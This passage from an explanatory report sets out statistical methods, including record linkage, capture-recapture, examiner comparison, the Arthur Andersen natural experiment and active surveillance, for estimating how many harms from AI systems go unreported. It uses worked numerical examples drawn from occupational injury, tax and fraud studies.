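Researchers can also check one set of records against others. Norwegian employers must tell the Labour Inspection Authority when an accident at work kills someone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) used national identity numbers to compare the Authority's records for 2000 to 2003 with death certificates, public compensation claims and private insurance claims. The four sources together contained 246 deaths in land-based industries, of which the Authority had recorded 171, or 70%.

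The law required employers to report these deaths, and the country is known for good records. A body that collects reports of lesser harm from AI is unlikely to do better. The Authority tended to miss deaths on the roads, in health and social services and in the military, so an empty record was weaker evidence in those sectors than in others.

A hospital could check a diagnostic program in the same way, by comparing the reports about it with its patients' later diagnoses. Patient records would have to show which program analyzed each scan. *Revolutionizing Utility of Big Data Analytics in Personalized Cardiovascular Healthcare* suggests that adding a unique identifier for each device to health records could improve this kind of monitoring. Linking records also requires access to private data, for which the Norwegian researchers needed approval from several public bodies. Linkage can't find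 harm that doesn't appear in any of the records, such as a biased rejection, which doesn't produce a hospital visit or an insurance claim.

### Capture-recapture

The size of the overlap between two lists of cases can show how many cases are missing from both. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count wild animals. The Dane Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it on plaice in a fjord in the 1890s.

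Suppose two teams search independently for incidents involving an AI model. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample, the first team found 40% of all incidents, so its 40 incidents are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams found 58 different incidents between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. The chance of detecting any one incident was therefore 40% for the first team, 30% for the second and 58% for both together. A system that causes several incidents is easier to catch. If it causes three, each with an independent 58% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.42³, or 93%.

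The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is only 12. The small-sample version of the formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives 97 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 129.

Gjertsen and colleagues tested the method. The Authority had 171 deaths and the register of death certificates had 141, with 98 in common, which gives an estimate of 246. Together the two sources contained 214 different deaths, so the estimate implied that they had missed 32, and the compensation and insurance records contained exactly 32 more. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the Authority's list with the public compensation claims gave an estimate of 265. Also, 58 of the 246 deaths appeared in only one source, so a few others were probably in none.

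*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four conditions for a sound estimate:

- Both lists cover the same population of cases.
- Researchers can reliably tell when two entries are the same case.
- The lists are independent, so being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.
- Every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

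Independence is often the hardest condition to satisfy. If there are 100 incidents and both teams read the same newspapers, they might find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. The formula then gives 50, half the true number, which makes each team look twice as good at detection as it is. If the teams divide the newspapers between them and only six incidents overlap, the formula gives 200.

Detecting this error requires at least three lists. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three lists of breast cancer patients, from a tissue registry, doctors' case meetings and a screening programme. Pairing the registry with the meetings gave an estimate of 814, and pairing it with the screening programme gave 766, but pairing the meetings with the programme gave 958. Patients on one of those last two lists were less likely to be on the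 other. The researchers merged these two lists, compared the result with the registry and estimated 803. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason.

Unequal chances of detection distort comparisons between groups even when the lists are independent. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared an official Swedish register of injuries with an insurer's records. They estimated that 3.4% of the injuries that put someone in hospital were missing from both, compared with 18.1% of those for which the worker sought no healthcare. The estimated share missing from both was also higher for workers in insecure, poorly paid jobs (22.6%) than for workers in secure ones (15.0%). An AI system used mainly on temporary staff could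 therefore have a cleaner record than one used on permanent staff only because a smaller share of the people it harms report it.

Some incidents have no chance of getting onto any list. Before Anthropic's search, the false murder tip in Philadelphia was one of them. Capture-recapture leaves such incidents out of the estimated total, even with more lists of the same kind.

The method could be tried on the two public collections of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two define an incident slightly differently, and the OECD's monitor also picks up articles that combine many events, so their entries are hard to match. Incident databases also rely on media coverage, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out, so the lists are not independent and the estimate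 would probably be too low.

Even a correct count of missing incidents would not measure the missing harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, uses one record for a whole malware campaign, however many victims it has. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), a study of migrant deaths at sea, deals with this by estimating the number of unreported incidents separately from the deaths in them.

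A developer's transcripts would suit the method better than news stories. The developer's staff and its embedded evaluators could search the same transcripts separately and compare what they found. They would have to use different search methods, because if both had the same AI model read the transcripts, it could make the same mistakes twice, and the large overlap would look like thorough detection.

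### Comparing inspectors

Capture-recapture needs two searches of the same cases, but agencies usually assign each case to one inspector. In *Detection Controlled Estimation*, Feinstein (1990) addressed this problem by estimating violations and detection together. One equation predicts how likely each person or company is to break the rules, given characteristics such as income, and the other predicts how likely a particular inspector is to find the violation.

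If two tax examiners each check 100 similar returns, and the first finds evasion in 30 and the second in 15, the second is probably about half as good at detecting it. If the first finds everything, 30% of these taxpayers evade tax, and the two examiners together catch 45 of 60 evaders, or 75%.

Feinstein applied a more elaborate version of this method to tax audits from 1982 and 1985 and found that the average examiner detected about half of all evasion. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) had already used the approach to study how detection rates varied among nuclear inspectors. The IRS still uses the method, and GAO reports that it raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

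The weak point is the assumption about the best examiner. If the first examiner in the example finds only half of the evasion, the data would look the same, but 60% of taxpayers would be evading and the two examiners together would be catching 37.5% of them. Feinstein warns that frequent evasion with poor detection can be hard to tell apart from rare evasion with good detection, so the method is more reliable for ranking examiners than for measuring how much they all miss. One result was also suspicious because the estimated detection rate was slightly lower for false deductions than for hidden income, even though false deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect.

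False alarms cause the opposite error. If the examiner who found 30 cases was wrong about ten of them, the method would count those ten as evasion that the other examiner had missed. The method also gives inaccurate results if a manager gives the most suspicious returns to the best examiners and the analysis doesn't allow for that.

New York's agency could assign bias audits to its reviewers at random and compare how many problems each finds. The comparison would show which reviewers need training, but it would not reveal unsuitable data if none of them can recognise it.

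### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A sudden increase in scrutiny can help measure what normally goes undetected. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, its other clients had to find new auditors. These auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

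Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose, to use invented figures, that frauds emerged at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, then normal scrutiny catches a third of it. The paper's actual best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

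To check whether Andersen's clients had been more crooked than other companies, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting for 1998–2000. Andersen's clients did not do significantly worse on any of them. In 2004–2006, once the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups' rates of detected misconduct no longer differed significantly.

The 33% estimate assumes that new auditors and journalists found every fraud, but they surely missed some. If they found only 80%, normal scrutiny catches 80% of 33%, or 26%, so 33% is best read as an upper limit. The estimate is also based on fairly small numbers, with only 21 cases of the kind that auditors exposed. The researchers use "fraud" loosely, since companies settled the lawsuits without a court deciding whether they had meant to deceive.

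An estimated 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. With a detection probability of 0.33, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises the chance that a company is honest from 90% to 93%. Auditors, a financial regulator and lawyers looking for reasons to sue all examine these companies. Few hiring tools are examined nearly as closely, so a vendor who assumes a detection probability above a third should have evidence for it.

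Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier found, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), that fraud detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, the SEC (the US financial regulator) or auditors. Access to information made people significantly more likely to come forward. Limits on protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could therefore considerably lower the chance of detection.

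A similar study of AI would need some companies to come under sudden scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. California's investigation of OpenAI wouldn't qualify, because an incident prompted it. A better opportunity would arise if a firm that audits hiring tools lost its reputation and all its clients had to commission new audits.

### Looking for harm instead of waiting for reports

The methods so far estimate how much a reporting system misses, while active surveillance is a way to miss less. In passive surveillance, an agency waits for doctors, companies or the public to send in reports. Investigators doing active surveillance decide in advance what counts as harm, then look for it in routine records or by contacting people. For a diagnostic program, they would list every patient it had assessed, search later records for missed diagnoses, and compare the rate of missed diagnoses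 with the rate among similar patients assessed without the program.

Investigators then know both the number of harms and the number of uses, according to *Active versus passive adverse event reporting after pediatric chiropractic manual therapy*. *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions* describes a 2012 pilot in Ontario, in which screening through pharmacies found adverse reactions to natural health products at 3,000 times the rate in Canada's passive system. Asking people about reactions also turns up minor and coincidental ones, so the ratio doesn't show how many serious reactions the passive system missed.

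The FDA's Sentinel Initiative actively monitors drugs and devices using electronic health data. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model, a table of pass rates by sex and Anthropic's search of its transcripts are also active methods.

Active surveillance makes the rule of three much more useful. Suppose investigators search the records of 30,000 patients for a particular injury, with a method that would catch 80% of cases, and find none. This is equivalent to fully observing 24,000 patients, so the upper bound is 3/24,000, or one injury in 8,000 patients. Investigators can measure the detection rate by running the search on patients already known to have the injury.

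The main drawbacks of active surveillance are that it takes time and money, and that investigators usually find only the kinds of harm they look for. Passive reports have long been useful for revealing unexpected problems, according to *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, so an agency needs both. Who chooses the records also matters, since Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of relevant transcripts.

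An easier alternative is to adjust existing reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by a rough measure of use, corrects for late reports, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in harm from a rise in publicity. These corrections can make trends more reliable, but they can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

### Questions to ask about a clean record

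Each question below is about a term in the odds formula, prior odds × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), or in the rule of three with under-reporting, 3/(*n*·*r*).

| Question | Term | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of harm, and how much of it, would make the system unacceptable? | The meaning of "acceptable", which *d* and *f* both depend on | A stated limit, such as one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applicants |
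| How likely was the system to be acceptable before anyone considered its record? | Prior odds | Tests before release; how similar systems turned out |
| If it were unacceptable, how likely is it that the public would know by now? | *d* | Test complaints, second reviews, a comparison like the Andersen study |
| Could an acceptable system have drawn a report anyway? | *f* | The rate of mistaken complaints; whether careful operators publish their own faults |
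| How often have people used this version, for this purpose? | *n* | Published mileage, patients or applicants |
| What share of harms gets into the record? | *r* | Linked records, capture-recapture, active surveillance |
| Could one cause have kept all the reports from appearing? | Independence, which limits both *d* and the effective *n* | Confidentiality clauses, agency priorities, harm visible only in totals |

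A vendor might say that its hiring tool has screened two million applicants without a single complaint of bias. Here *n* is large, but *r* may be tiny because applicants can't see the harm. If one wrongful rejection in 100,000 leads to a complaint, *n*·*r* is 20 and the upper bound is 3/20, or 15%, which would allow up to 300,000 wrongful rejections. Even that calculation fails if the bias is visible only in aggregate results, so the buyer should ask the vendor for the tool's pass rates by sex and race.
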